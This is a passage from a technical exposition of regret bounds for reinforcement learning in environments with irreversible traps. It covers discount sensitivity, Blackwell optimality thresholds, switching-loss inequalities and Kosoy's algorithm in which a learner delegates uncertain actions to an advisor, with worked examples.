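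The bracket is at most the bias span, so a state's value lies within (1−γ) times the bias span of its long-run value. Differentiating the formula shows that the slope is at most twice the bias span. For the lower bound, the slope approaches −h as γ approaches 1, and the largest |h| is at least half the bias span. So over any range of discount factors up to 1, τ is between half the bias span and twice the bias span. This fits Kosoy's remark that τ is "closely related" to the bias span, which appears in many regret bounds for environments without traps.

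For those environments people often use the diameter instead, which is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. Zurek and Chen note that the optimal bias span never exceeds the diameter. But an environment with a trap has an infinite diameter, because no route leads back. Environment X from the first section has an infinite diameter, even though its τ is 0. A theorem that covers traps can therefore use τ and handle the permanent losses separately through the definition of safe actions.

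### Two ways to bound τ from above

The first bound uses how quickly the reference policy settles down. Kosoy states it for the optimal policy. Suppose that after n steps the probabilities of being in each state differ from their eventual repeating pattern by at most Fλⁿ, where λ is less than 1 and the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability of any event. Let P be the longest period with which the pattern repeats. Then

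τ ≤ F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P.

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step n differs from the repeating pattern by at most Fλⁿ. This difference has weight (1−γ)γⁿ in the value, and the derivative of that weight with respect to γ is (1−γ)nγⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ. Summed over all steps, the first term adds at most Fλ/(1−λ) to the rate at which the value changes with γ, and the second adds at most F/(1−λ), for a total of at most F(1+λ)/(1−λ). The repeating pattern adds at most P, because each of the P rewards in a cycle has a weight that changes with γ at a rate of at most 1.

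In the recovery example, the chance of still being in the bad state after n steps is (1−p)ⁿ, so F = 1, λ = 1 − p and P = 1. At p = 0.1 the bound is 19 + 1 = 20, twice the true τ. The period term can be looser than that. A machine that earns 1 per hour for 12 hours of daylight and 0 for 12 hours of night has a period of 24, but its τ is only about 3.

The second bound uses the time it takes to reach familiar ground. Suppose there is a region of states in which sensitivity is at most B, and the reference policy reaches it from anywhere else in K steps or fewer on average. Then

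τ ≤ 3K + B.

To see why, let N be the random number of steps before arrival. The value of the starting state is the discounted reward collected on the way plus γᴺ times the value on arrival. When γ changes, it affects this sum in four places:

- the weight 1 − γ in front of the rewards on the way, which adds at most N to the slope
- the powers of γ on those rewards, which add at most another N
- the factor γᴺ, which also adds at most N
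- the value on arrival, which adds at most B

Averaging over N gives 3K + B. In the recovery example, the region can be just the good state, with B = 0 and K = 10, so the bound is 30. The bad state gives no reward, so the first two effects are zero and the true value of 10 comes entirely from the third.

Designers may find this bound easier to use than the first, because mixing rates are abstract and operators tend to record repair times. It also works if the familiar region contains several permanent outcomes, as long as B covers each of them. The same argument later bounds τ by the time needed to remove a danger.

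### When the optimal policy changes with γ

A fixed baseline has one value function, but a different policy can be optimal at each γ. Suppose the agent must choose once between two jobs. The short job pays 1 per step for 10 steps and then nothing, and the steady job pays 0.5 per step forever. Scaled by 1 − γ, the short job is worth 1 − γ¹⁰ and the steady job is worth 0.5, so the short job is better when γ is below about 0.933 and the steady job is better above that.

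Taking the short job is unsafe because it lowers long-run value from 0.5 to 0. A sane advisor therefore never takes it. But at γ = 0.9, taking it is optimal and worth 0.65, so a learner that takes only safe actions has a regret of 0.15 however much it learns. Kosoy's theorem on regret against the optimal policy excludes such cases by requiring γ to be above a threshold that depends on the environment.

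The threshold comes from Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give the standard argument that every finite MDP has such a policy. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross only finitely many times. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, there is a last crossing, after which their ranking stays the same as γ approaches 1.

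Grand-Clément and Petrik also separate two thresholds that earlier papers had often confused. Above the lower one, a particular Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. Above the higher one, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, *every* optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In their example, an agent makes a single choice among three actions with these unnormalized values:

- action 1 is worth 1 at every γ
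- action 2 is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2
- action 3 is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which touches 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else

Action 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 an agent that solves for an optimal policy might choose action 3, which ties with action 1. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. Kosoy's definition also gives 3/4, because it requires the optimal actions at γ to be exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. The lower threshold of 1/2 would probably be enough for the bound on losses, since the proof needs only one Blackwell-optimal policy that stays optimal from γ upwards.

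Checking one discount factor gives little information about the threshold. For any finite list of discount factors, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct an environment with only two policies, where the optimal policy switches between them at each discount factor on the list.

A guarantee against a fixed baseline does not require γ to be above a threshold. The baseline's value is a smooth function of γ, so the mean value theorem applies at any γ, provided that τ covers the range from γ to 1. This is a practical reason to choose the baseline as the reference policy, because the threshold for the optimal policy can be extremely close to 1.

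### How close to 1 the threshold can be

If the numbers that describe an environment can be arbitrary, there is no general bound. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives x per step forever. The second is better only when the discount factor γ is greater than 1 − x, and this threshold approaches 1 as x approaches 0.

Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore assume that all probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator. The values of two policies cross where a certain polynomial in γ is zero, and that polynomial is also zero at γ = 1. A result from number theory gives a minimum distance between different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so the last crossing is at least that far below 1. This upper bound on the last crossing requires no assumption about the structure of the environment, so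 it also covers environments with traps.

The bound also corresponds to an enormous horizon. For two states, a common denominator of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula puts the threshold below 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, so a horizon of about 2.5 × 10²² steps is certainly long enough. The recovery example with p = 0.1 meets these conditions, but if the agent's only alternative is to stay in the bad state, the true threshold is 0 because escaping is optimal at every positive γ.

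*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens these bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. It covers two-player games, of which an MDP is the one-player case. But it also cites earlier results showing that, with n states and random transitions, the horizon needed can be on the order of 2^(n/3), so every 30 additional states multiply it by about 1,000. These are worst cases, and ordinary environments may have far lower thresholds, but there is no general way to certify that without heavy computation.

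A less demanding criterion can have a much lower threshold. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) studies increasingly strict criteria, from long-run average reward through bias to Blackwell optimality. If the goal is only the best long-run average and nothing is random, Allamigeon and colleagues cite an upper bound of 8Wn³ on the required horizon, where n is the number of states and W is the largest reward in whole units. For 10 states and rewards of 0 or 1, that is 8,000 steps.

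Some researchers deliberately plan with a γ below the threshold. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) divides the resulting loss into the part caused by the shorter planning horizon and the part caused by an inaccurate model. With little data, shortening the horizon can reduce the second part by more than it increases the first, and the paper's results suggest that this is more likely when the agent can't observe the full state. However, planning with a lower γ is dangerous for a baseline guarantee. An agent that plans at γ = 0.9 takes the short job in the earlier example, but if its owners care about γ = 0.999, that job is worth 0.01 to them and the steady job is worth 0.5.

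### Choosing a horizon from the bias span

When the goal is the long-run average and the environment has no traps, designers can use the bias span to choose the horizon length. Zurek and Chen assume a simulator that can produce n independent samples of the outcome of each action in each state. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from these samples and solves the estimated environment at a suitable γ.

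By the exact formula above, discounting distorts values by at most (1−γ)H, where H is an upper bound on the bias span. Sampling error adds a distortion of order √(H·ℓ/n), where ℓ is a logarithm of the number of state-action pairs divided by the allowed failure probability. Zurek and Chen set the horizon at

1/(1 − γ) = √(nH/ℓ),

which makes the two distortions equal in size. A longer horizon would reduce only the error from discounting, which would no longer be the main problem. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method that fixes its sample counts in advance can do better over all environments with bias span up to H.

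For example, with two states, two actions, H = 10, n = 100,000 and a 5% failure probability, the horizon is about 390 steps and each distortion is about 0.025. However, the theorem has a constant of 802, so it guarantees nothing at this sample size. Guaranteeing a long-run average within 0.1 of the best would take about 4 billion samples of each action in each state. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimize the constant, so the result is more useful for showing how the horizon should scale than for the number itself.

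The recipe requires knowing H in advance. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) notes that the span is generally unknown and reports that estimating it first provably fails to achieve the best sample count. Zurek and Chen describe an earlier algorithm of theirs that works without knowing H. It uses a statistical test to choose among a short list of candidate discount factors and needs slightly more samples. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to environments with uncertain transition probabilities, with one algorithm that needs the span and another that does not.

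These results do not replace an advisor, because a simulator lets the agent try a fatal action any number of times, and the theorem assumes that the agent can travel in both directions between any two states it can keep returning to. The comparison of the bias span with the horizon still carries over to baseline guarantees.

### What data can and can't tell

In Kosoy's setting, designers can compute τ for every hypothesis on their finite list, so they don't have to estimate it from experience. The regret bound uses the average τ. If nine hypotheses have τ = 10 and a tenth has τ = 1,000, the average is 109, so one pessimistic hypothesis with a very slow recovery can weaken the guarantee for all of them.

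If there is no such list, records of the baseline can provide an estimate. Suppose operators have seen the baseline recover from a fault 20 times, in 10 steps on average. If the chance of recovery is the same on every step, the true average is below about 15 steps with 95% confidence. If this is the only fault, and the reward is 0 during the fault and 1 on every step of normal operation, then τ is also below about 15, and τ(1−γ) is below about 0.15 at γ = 0.99.

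τ is hard to estimate from fault records. It is a maximum over states, so the slowest recovery determines it even if the fault is rare. A plant may have thousands of records of blown fuses and none of a flooded basement. Averaging recovery times over all faults would hide the slowest recovery.

Analysts can also use one long record to calculate the value of a state at several discount factors and compare the results. In the recovery example with p = 0.1, the bad state is worth 0.908 at γ = 0.99 and 0.952 at γ = 0.995, a slope of about 8.8. By the mean value theorem, the true τ over any range that includes both discount factors must be at least this large. Analysts can therefore get a lower bound on τ from such data, subject to sampling error, but an upper bound requires an assumption about the states and horizons that the record doesn't cover.

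The same comparison can help distinguish a slow recovery from a trap. Lefebvre and Durand use value-function variation, the largest difference between the unnormalized values of two states. In the recovery example with p = 0.1, it is 9.2 at γ = 0.99 and 9.9 at γ = 0.999, and it levels off at 10 as γ approaches 1. In environment X, it is 100 and 1,000 at the same two discount factors, and it keeps growing in proportion to the horizon because the loss never ends. In the recovery example with p = 0.001, it is 91 and 500, so the recovery looks much like a trap until the horizon is well beyond 1,000 steps.

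No finite record settles the question completely. If the agent has spent 1,000 steps in the bad state without escaping, the escape probability may be 0, but at p = 0.001 the same thing would happen 37% of the time. In the first case τ is 0 and in the second it is 1,000. At γ = 0.99 the uncertainty hardly affects the decision, because the state is worth less than 0.1 either way and the agent should stay out of it. At γ = 0.9999 the state could be worth 0 or 0.91, and the designers would have to find out how recovery works before deciding how cautious the agent should be about entering it.

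## Bounding the loss from switching policies

A single safe departure from the reference policy lowers normalized value by at most 2τ(1−γ), but a learner may depart from it on every step. Kosoy gives an exact formula for the total loss. The difference at each step is the value of following the reference policy from the current state, minus the value of taking the learner's action once and following the reference policy afterwards. The total loss equals the discounted sum of these differences, averaged over the learner's possible histories.

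If every step can add a loss of 2τ(1−γ), this sum can reach almost 2τ. In the recovery example, where the agent needs 10 steps on average to leave a state that gives no reward, τ is 10 and the limit is about 20. Normalized value can't fall by more than 1, so the limit is useless, and a longer horizon doesn't improve it.

The remedy is to use τ once per block of T steps instead of once per step. The proof compares rewards directly within a block and applies τ only at the end, to bound how much worse the learner's final state can be than the one the reference policy would have reached.

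### The inequality

Number the blocks from 0, so that block n begins at step nT. The hybrid policy Hₙ copies the learner until block n begins and follows the reference policy from then on, which makes H₀ the reference policy itself. Let r(k) be the reward at step k, and let Bₙ be the reward in block n, discounted back to the start of the block:

Bₙ = (1 − γ)·[r(nT) + γ·r(nT + 1) + … + γ^(T−1)·r(nT + T − 1)].

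The central inequality is then

shortfall ≤ Σₙ γ^(nT)·(E[Bₙ under Hₙ] − E[Bₙ under the learner]) + 2τγᵀ(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ).

The sum over blocks is the *within-block term*. It measures how much more the reference policy would have earned in each block if it had taken over at the start, from the state the learner had reached. The rest is the *switching term*, which covers each block's effect on everything after it.

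The hybrid policies exist only in the proof, so nobody has to hand control back in practice. The inequality also holds for every block length and for learners that ignore blocks. Kosoy's algorithm follows one plan per block only because this makes the within-block term easier to bound.

### Deriving it

Hₙ and the learner behave identically for the first nT steps, and the remaining steps have a total weight of only γ^(nT). The value of Hₙ therefore approaches the learner's value as n grows. Since H₀ is the reference policy, the shortfall is the sum of the changes from each hybrid to the next:

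shortfall = [V(H₀) − V(H₁)] + [V(H₁) − V(H₂)] + [V(H₂) − V(H₃)] + …

This is called a telescoping sum because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. It requires only that γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded.

Now compare Hₙ with Hₙ₊₁. Both copy the learner before block n, and both follow the reference policy after it. Inside the block, Hₙ follows the reference policy while Hₙ₊₁ still copies the learner. Let s′ be the state in which the next block begins, and V(s′, γ) the value of following the reference policy from there. Then

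V(Hₙ) − V(Hₙ₊₁) = γ^(nT)·(E[Bₙ under Hₙ] − E[Bₙ under the learner])
+ γ^((n+1)T)·(E[V(s′, γ) under Hₙ] − E[V(s′, γ) under the learner]).

The top line is the block's share of the within-block term. The bottom line compares the states left at the end of the block. Writing their value as V(s′, γ) assumes that the reference policy is *stationary*, meaning it chooses actions from the current state alone. If the reference policy were an operator who remembers earlier faults, the state would have to include those memories, because otherwise two handovers in the same state could have different values.

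The next step replaces values at γ with long-run values. By the mean value theorem, V(s′, γ) lies within τ(1−γ) of V⁰(s′). The bottom line contains two such values, one for each policy, so the replacement changes their difference by at most 2τ(1−γ):

E[V(s′, γ) under Hₙ] − E[V(s′, γ) under the learner]
≤ E[V⁰(s′) under Hₙ] − E[V⁰(s′) under the learner] + 2τ(1 − γ).

This is the only place where the discount sensitivity enters.

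We still have to show that the difference in long-run value is zero or negative, which requires the learner's actions to be safe. Under the reference policy, expected long-run value stays constant from one step to the next (it is a martingale), because one step of reward has no weight in the long run. If the learner takes a safe action a in state s, the average long-run value of the next state is Q⁰_ref(s, a), which is at least V⁰_ref(s) by the definition of a safe action. Expected long-run value therefore never falls under the learner.

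Hₙ and the learner start block n with the same probability of being in each state, so their expected long-run values are equal. Suppose this value is 0.8. At the end of the block, it is still 0.8 under Hₙ and at least 0.8 under the learner, so Hₙ's value minus the learner's is at most zero. This leaves only the term 2τ(1−γ), weighted by γ^((n+1)T).

Adding up these leftovers over all blocks gives

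2τ(1 − γ)·(γᵀ + γ^(2T) + γ^(3T) + …) = 2τ(1 − γ)·γᵀ/(1 − γᵀ),

which is the switching term.

### Two versions and their exact conditions

Kosoy's 2019 paper proves the inequality for the optimal policy. The version for an arbitrary stationary reference policy is one of a set of 2017 results on preventing catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone. MIRI noted that the 2019 paper does not include these results. The two versions have the same right-hand side but hold under different conditions.

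| | Against the optimal policy | Against any stationary reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Takes only Blackwell-optimal actions | Any rule that depends only on the current state |
| Discount factor | Above the environment's threshold | Any value between 0 and 1 |
| Learner's actions | Safe under the optimal policy | Safe relative to the reference policy |
| Where they must be safe | After every history the learner can produce | After every history the environment allows |
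| Where τ must limit the slope | From γ to 1 | From 0 to 1 |
| Learner's expected long-run value | Stays constant | Never falls |

The threshold appears in the optimal version because V there is the best achievable value at γ. After a handover, the reference policy must achieve that value, and a Blackwell-optimal policy is certain to do so only when γ is above the threshold.

Two of the conditions in the right-hand column are stricter than necessary. The mean value theorem uses only the slopes between γ and 1, so τ doesn't have to cover smaller discount factors. The learner's behavior after histories it can never produce doesn't affect its value, so the other condition doesn't have to cover those histories.

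The safety condition can also be weaker than in either version. Both versions require every action the learner might take to be safe, but the derivation only needs the learner's random choice of action not to lower expected long-run value. Consider the baseline that flips a coin between two doors. A learner that flips the same coin fails the published condition because it might take the worse door, but expected long-run value doesn't change, so the inequality still holds. A learner that always took the worse door would fail even the weaker condition.

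When the learner delegates, the advisor's action counts as part of the learner's behaviour. The safety condition therefore applies to the learner and advisor together, so Kosoy requires the advisor to take only safe actions.

### The size of the switching term

In the recovery example τ is 10. The table gives the switching term for three block lengths and three discount factors.

| Block length T | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | 2τ/T |
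|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.89 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.999 and T = 10, the term is 1.99. Since the shortfall can never exceed 1, the inequality gives no information unless the within-block term is strongly negative. At T = 100 the term is 0.19, which is informative but still large, and at T = 1,000 it is 0.012.

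When a block is much shorter than the horizon, γᵀ is close to 1 and 1 − γᵀ is close to (1−γ)T, so the factors of 1−γ cancel and the switching term is roughly 2τ/T. The term is always below 2τ/T because (1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) equals 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), a sum of T numbers that are all larger than γᵀ.

The table shows that, with T fixed at 100, the switching term rises towards 0.2 as γ approaches 1 and the horizon lengthens. Each block end matters less, but the horizon contains proportionally more of them. The term vanishes only if T grows along with the horizon.

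The block length T determines how much of the loss falls under the switching term and how much under the within-block term. At T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, a block lasts ten horizons and the switching term is almost zero, but only because nearly all the weight lies inside block 0, where the inequality compares the learner with the reference policy from the start. The within-block term is then almost the whole shortfall. At the opposite extreme, T = 1, the within-block term is exactly zero, because the reward at a step depends on the state already reached. The switching term is then 2τγ, or 19.98 at γ = 0.999, which is the useless bound that results from counting a switching loss at every step.

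Kosoy's proof of the main theorem drops the factor γᵀ from the numerator when applying the inequality. This raises the switching term by exactly 2τ(1−γ), which is 0.02 at γ = 0.999. The relative increase is small at T = 10 and T = 100, but at T = 1,000 the term nearly triples, from 0.012 to 0.032.

### How much of this loss is real

We can check whether a learner can actually lose this much by adding an action to the recovery example that moves the agent from the good state to the bad one. This action is safe because the reference policy eventually recovers from the bad state. Suppose a learner repeatedly follows the reference policy for 99 steps and takes this action on the 100th.

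With T = 100, the within-block term is zero. The learner acts exactly as the reference policy would until the last step of each block, and the effect of that last action appears only in the next block. By then the comparison has restarted with both the learner and the hybrid policy in the bad state, so the switching term has to cover the whole loss.

At γ = 0.999, the learner's true shortfall is 0.094, or about 10 lost units of reward in every 100 steps. The switching term is 0.19, about twice the shortfall, because the good state is worth 1 at every γ and half of the allowance of 2τ(1−γ) goes unused. The bound is therefore fairly tight for a learner that makes a recoverable mistake in every block.

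The bound on the switching loss is smaller for a learner that departs from the reference policy in only a few blocks. If the learner copies the reference policy throughout block n, then Hₙ and Hₙ₊₁ are the same policy and the block adds nothing to the shortfall. If it departs from the reference policy in only K blocks, the switching loss is at most 2Kτ(1−γ). For K = 5 and τ = 10, this bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, whatever the block length. Neither published version states this bound, but it follows from the derivation. It applies only when the learner has a policy to copy, so it is more useful for a known baseline than for an unknown optimal policy.

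### If some actions are not quite safe

Without the safety condition, the inequality can fail by a wide margin. In environment X from the first section, the good state is worth 1 and the trap 0 at every γ, so τ = 0. A learner that enters the trap on its first move has a true shortfall of 0.999 at γ = 0.999. With T = 50, it loses 49 units in block 0 and nothing in later blocks, which all begin in the trap, so the within-block term is 0.048. The switching term is 0. The bound omits the remaining 0.951, which is the fall in long-run value from 1 to 0 at the end of block 0, discounted by γ⁵⁰.

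Small violations do limited damage. Suppose that each of the learner's steps may lower expected long-run value by at most δ. An action with probability δ of permanent loss meets this condition, since long-run value can't fall by more than 1. Over a block, expected long-run value then falls by at most Tδ, and the inequality needs an extra term:

Tδ·γᵀ/(1 − γᵀ), which is less than δ/(1 − γ).

This limit follows directly from the derivation but is not a published theorem. At γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.0001, the extra term is at most 0.1. A learner that otherwise earns 1 on every step but has a 0.0001 chance per step of falling into a trap has a true shortfall of 0.091. At δ = 0.001, the limit rises to 1 and is no longer informative, while the true shortfall of a learner with a 0.001 chance per step of falling into the trap is 0.50.

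Unlike the switching term, this loss does not shrink when the blocks get longer. It also grows with the horizon. A risk of δ = 0.0001 per step adds at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, but this bound rises to 1 at γ = 0.9999. For the loss to vanish as γ approaches 1, δ must shrink faster than 1−γ.

A risk that the learner takes only once is much less serious than one it keeps taking. If all its unsafe actions together lower expected long-run value by 0.01, they add at most 0.01 to the shortfall at any horizon. For example, the learner that always picks the worse of the two doors gives up 0.1 of long-run value in a single choice, so the extra term is at most 0.1.

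Kosoy's learner takes this kind of one-off risk because it drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely. If a dropped hypothesis is true, an action that looks safe may not be. The proof uses an imaginary setting in which an extra signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the learner is about to drop it. Every action is safe in that setting, so the inequality applies without an extra term. The real learner behaves differently only if it drops the true hypothesis, so the correction to the average shortfall is about as large as the probability of dropping it. That probability was at most 0.9% in the earlier example with ten hypotheses.

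### The loss inside each block

A learner can do very badly even when every action is safe and the switching term is small. Suppose it enters the bad state on its first move and then waits there forever, although the reference policy would try to escape on every step. Waiting is safe because escape remains possible. At γ = 0.999, the true shortfall is 0.999. With T = 100, the switching term is still 0.19, but the within-block term is 0.90, because in almost every block the reference policy would have escaped after about 10 steps and earned a reward on each of the other 90.

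The weights of the blocks add up to 1, so the within-block term is a weighted average of how much less the learner earns per step than the hybrid policies do. If it earns 0.02 less per step in every block, the term is 0.02, regardless of the horizon. The term vanishes only if the learner stops losing reward in most blocks. Losing all reward in five blocks of 100 steps adds at most 0.48 to the term at γ = 0.999 and 0.05 at γ = 0.9999.

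When the reference policy is optimal, the within-block term is a form of the episodic regret described in the first section, with each block as an episode. Episodic regret alone leaves out the losses that entering a trap causes in later episodes. Here the safety condition excludes traps, and the switching term accounts for recoverable damage that carries over from one block to the next. Results about episodic regret can therefore contribute to a guarantee measured from the start, provided that something else keeps the learner's actions safe.

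The within-block term can also be negative, even when the learner does worse than the reference policy in the long run. Suppose a worn machine earns 0.9 per step. The reference policy stops it for a repair that takes 5 steps without reward, after which it earns 1 per step. The learner never repairs it. In a block of 20 steps, the reference policy would earn about 15 and the learner earns 18, so the learner earns more in every block. Its true shortfall at γ = 0.999 is still 0.095, because the reference policy needs only one repair and then earns more forever.

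The inequality still holds here. τ is about 5, so with T = 20 the within-block term is −0.16 and the switching term is 0.50, for a total of 0.35. With T = 100, the block is long enough for the repair to gain more reward than it loses. The within-block term rises to 0.05, the switching term falls to 0.10, and the total of 0.14 is much closer to the true loss. A learner judged only by its reward over 20 steps would have no reason to make the repair, so blocks need to be long enough for the advantage of a good plan to appear.

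## Deciding when to act and when to ask the advisor

A learner that doesn't know its environment needs a rule that keeps its actions safe, as the bound on switching losses requires, and still lets it find a good plan. Under Kosoy's rule, delegation, a learner that can't be confident its planned action is safe lets the advisor choose the action for that step and observes the choice. J. Clouse studied learners of this kind in 1997 under the name "ask for help", but without a regret bound.

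### The algorithm step by step

The designers start by writing down N hypotheses. Each one consists of a full set of transition probabilities and a description of how the advisor would act in every state if those probabilities were correct. The states, actions, starting state and rewards are the same in all of them, so the learner knows how good each state is but not which actions lead there. Under every hypothesis the advisor must be ε-sane, so for each one the designers can compute a plan made up of optimal actions that the advisor takes with probability above ε. The learner begins with belief 1/N in each hypothesis and then proceeds as follows:

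1. At the start of each block of T steps, draw one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs.
2. On each step, look up the action that this hypothesis's plan prescribes in the current state.
3. Compare the action with every live hypothesis, meaning every hypothesis whose belief is above zero. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, take it. Otherwise delegate.
4. Observe the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action. Update all beliefs by Bayes' rule.
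5. Set any belief below η to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.

Step 3 uses only the written descriptions of the advisor, so the learner can carry it out without contacting anyone.

As long as the true hypothesis is live, this test allows only actions that the real advisor might take. A false hypothesis therefore can't lead the learner into a trap, but it can still make the learner waste blocks on a bad plan or ask unnecessary questions. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves open how much harm an adversary could do by controlling part of the learner's prior beliefs.

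Without step 5, a hypothesis with a belief of one in a billion could block an action as easily as one with a belief of one half. Dropping the very unlikely hypotheses lets the learner take what Kosoy calls calculated risks.

The hypothesis drawn for the current block may fall below η before the block ends. The learner then has no plan until it draws a new hypothesis at the next block. For the remaining steps it takes any action that the advisor might take under every live hypothesis, and it delegates if no such action exists. These steps are safe but may earn little, because waiting can be one of the allowed actions. The learner can drop at most N − 1 hypotheses before its beliefs have to be reset, so with ten hypotheses and T = 50 it spends fewer than 450 steps without a plan.

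### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose a machine offers the same two actions, c and d, on every step. Action d always earns 0.5. Under hypothesis G (good), action c earns 1, and the advisor takes c with probability 0.25 and d otherwise. Under hypothesis F (fatal), action c permanently breaks the machine, and the advisor always takes d. The learner starts with belief 0.5 in each hypothesis, and η is 0.02.

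If the learner draws F, it plans to take d. The advisor might take d under both hypotheses, so the learner takes it without asking. Because d has the same result under both, the learner starts the next block with the same beliefs.

If the learner draws G, its plan is to take c, which the advisor never does under F. The learner therefore delegates. If the advisor takes c, hypothesis F is impossible, and the learner takes c on its own from then on. If the advisor takes d, the odds on G relative to F fall by a factor of 0.75. After n delegations without c, the belief in G is

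0.75ⁿ / (1 + 0.75ⁿ).

This is 0.053 after 10 delegations, 0.023 after 13 and 0.0175 after 14. The 14th delegation takes it below η, so the learner drops G and from then on takes d, the only action the advisor might take under F. If T is 20, the learner can drop G with six steps of the block left.

If F is true, the learner loses nothing by delegating 14 times, because d is the best action. If G is true, the advisor takes c within 14 delegations with probability 98.2%, and the learner delegates about four times on average. In the other 1.8% of cases, the learner wrongly drops G and loses half its reward forever.

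With T = 20 and γ = 0.999, the learner's regret under G is about 0.02. Almost half of this comes from blocks in which the learner draws F before it first draws G. The advisor's choices of d add about 0.001, and the risk of wrongly dropping G adds about 0.009. At longer horizons the first two losses shrink towards zero, but the loss from wrongly dropping G does not, so η has to fall as the horizon grows.

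The random draw is essential. Suppose the learner instead began 60% confident in F and always followed the likelier hypothesis. It would take d on every step and never ask, and nothing it saw would change its beliefs. If G were true, it would lose half its reward forever. With a random draw, every live hypothesis has a probability of at least η of guiding the next block.

### Why the number of questions is limited

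The proof bounds how often the agent delegates to the advisor by tracking the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy. Entropy is ln N for N equally likely hypotheses, or 0.69 for two and 2.3 for ten. Observations lower it on average, and it can't fall below zero. So if every delegation lowers expected entropy by at least some fixed amount, the expected number of delegations is at most ln N divided by that amount.

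Such an amount exists because the learner delegates only when the live hypotheses disagree about the advisor. The hypothesis the learner drew gives the planned action a probability above ε, while at least one other live hypothesis gives it probability zero. Each of these hypotheses has belief at least η. The learner's overall forecast averages over all live hypotheses, so it can't be close to both of these conflicting forecasts.

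To turn this into a number, Kosoy sets a dividing line between 0 and ε. If the overall forecast for the planned action is above the line, it is far from the hypotheses that rule the action out. If it is below the line, it is far from those that give the action a probability above ε. The proof places the line so that both cases yield the same minimum:

information per delegation ≥ η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)).

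For small ε, this minimum is about 0.37ηε. It also holds when the learner has lost its plan in the middle of a block. The learner then delegates only if each available action is ruled out by at least one live hypothesis, so any action the advisor takes is evidence against at least one hypothesis.

The expected number of delegations is therefore of order ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 12,300. This number does not depend on the horizon, so it would be about 62% of the steps in a run of 20,000 but only about 1.2% in a run of a million.

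The bound can be far too high. In the example with G and F, it allows 346 delegations, but the learner needs only 9 on average across the two hypotheses. The first delegation yields about 0.096 units of information and the 14th about 0.023, while the proof assumes only 0.002 for each. The proof's figure is so low because it must cover disagreements in which one side has a belief of only η, whereas the two hypotheses in the example start with equal belief.

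### Why the learner's plans improve

The learner also loses reward when it follows the wrong plan. To bound this loss, the proof introduces a lucky learner, which acts like the real one until a block starts and then draws the true hypothesis. The lucky learner still delegates whenever the real learner would if it had drawn that hypothesis.

In that block, the lucky learner can do worse than the optimal policy only if it delegates at least once. The proof bounds how often the real learner delegates. Since the real learner draws the true hypothesis with probability at least η, the lucky learner delegates at most 1/η times as often as the real learner in the block. The expected number of blocks in which the lucky learner delegates is therefore of order ln N/(η²ε). Each block has weight about (1−γ)T, so this part of the loss is of order (1−γ)T ln N/(η²ε).

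The other part is the gap in reward between the lucky learner, which draws the true hypothesis, and the real one, which draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs. If this gap is noticeable, the rewards in the block are evidence about which hypothesis is true. A gap of g per step yields at least 2ηg² units of information per block. With g = 0.1 and η = 0.01 this is 0.0002, so with ten hypotheses, whose total uncertainty is 2.3, there can be at most about 11,500 such blocks on average. The discounted gaps add up to a loss of at most about √((1−γ)T ln N/(2η)).

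This part of the method comes from posterior sampling, which Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy applied to reinforcement learning in 2013. Kosoy added a test for when to delegate and an argument that the test doesn't prevent the learner from finding a good plan.

All these calculations assume the imaginary setting from the previous section, where an extra signal keeps the belief in the true hypothesis at η or above. The argument about the lucky learner depends on this lower bound. The real learner has no such signal, so it can drop the true hypothesis. The probability of this, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N−1). In the example, this limit is 2% and the actual probability is 0.9%.

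### The theorem and its rate

Kosoy's main theorem adds up these losses. Let τ̄ be the average discount sensitivity of the N hypotheses and |A| the number of actions. If γ is above the threshold of every hypothesis, there is a constant C such that

average regret ≤ C · [ηN + τ̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N/η) + (1−γ)T ln N · (1/ε + |A|)/η²].

| Term | Loss that it covers |
|---|---|
| ηN | Dropping the true hypothesis |
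| τ̄/T | Switching from block to block |
| √((1−γ)T ln N/η) | Following the plan of a false hypothesis |
| (1−γ)T ln N · (1/ε + \|A\|)/η² | Delegating to an advisor who may choose poorly |

The average is over which of the N hypotheses is true. The number of actions appears because the proof needs ε to be smaller than 1/|A|.

The theorem also limits the number of questions. The probability that the learner delegates more than K times, averaged in the same way, is at most

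C · [ηN + ln N · (1/ε + |A|)/(Kη)].

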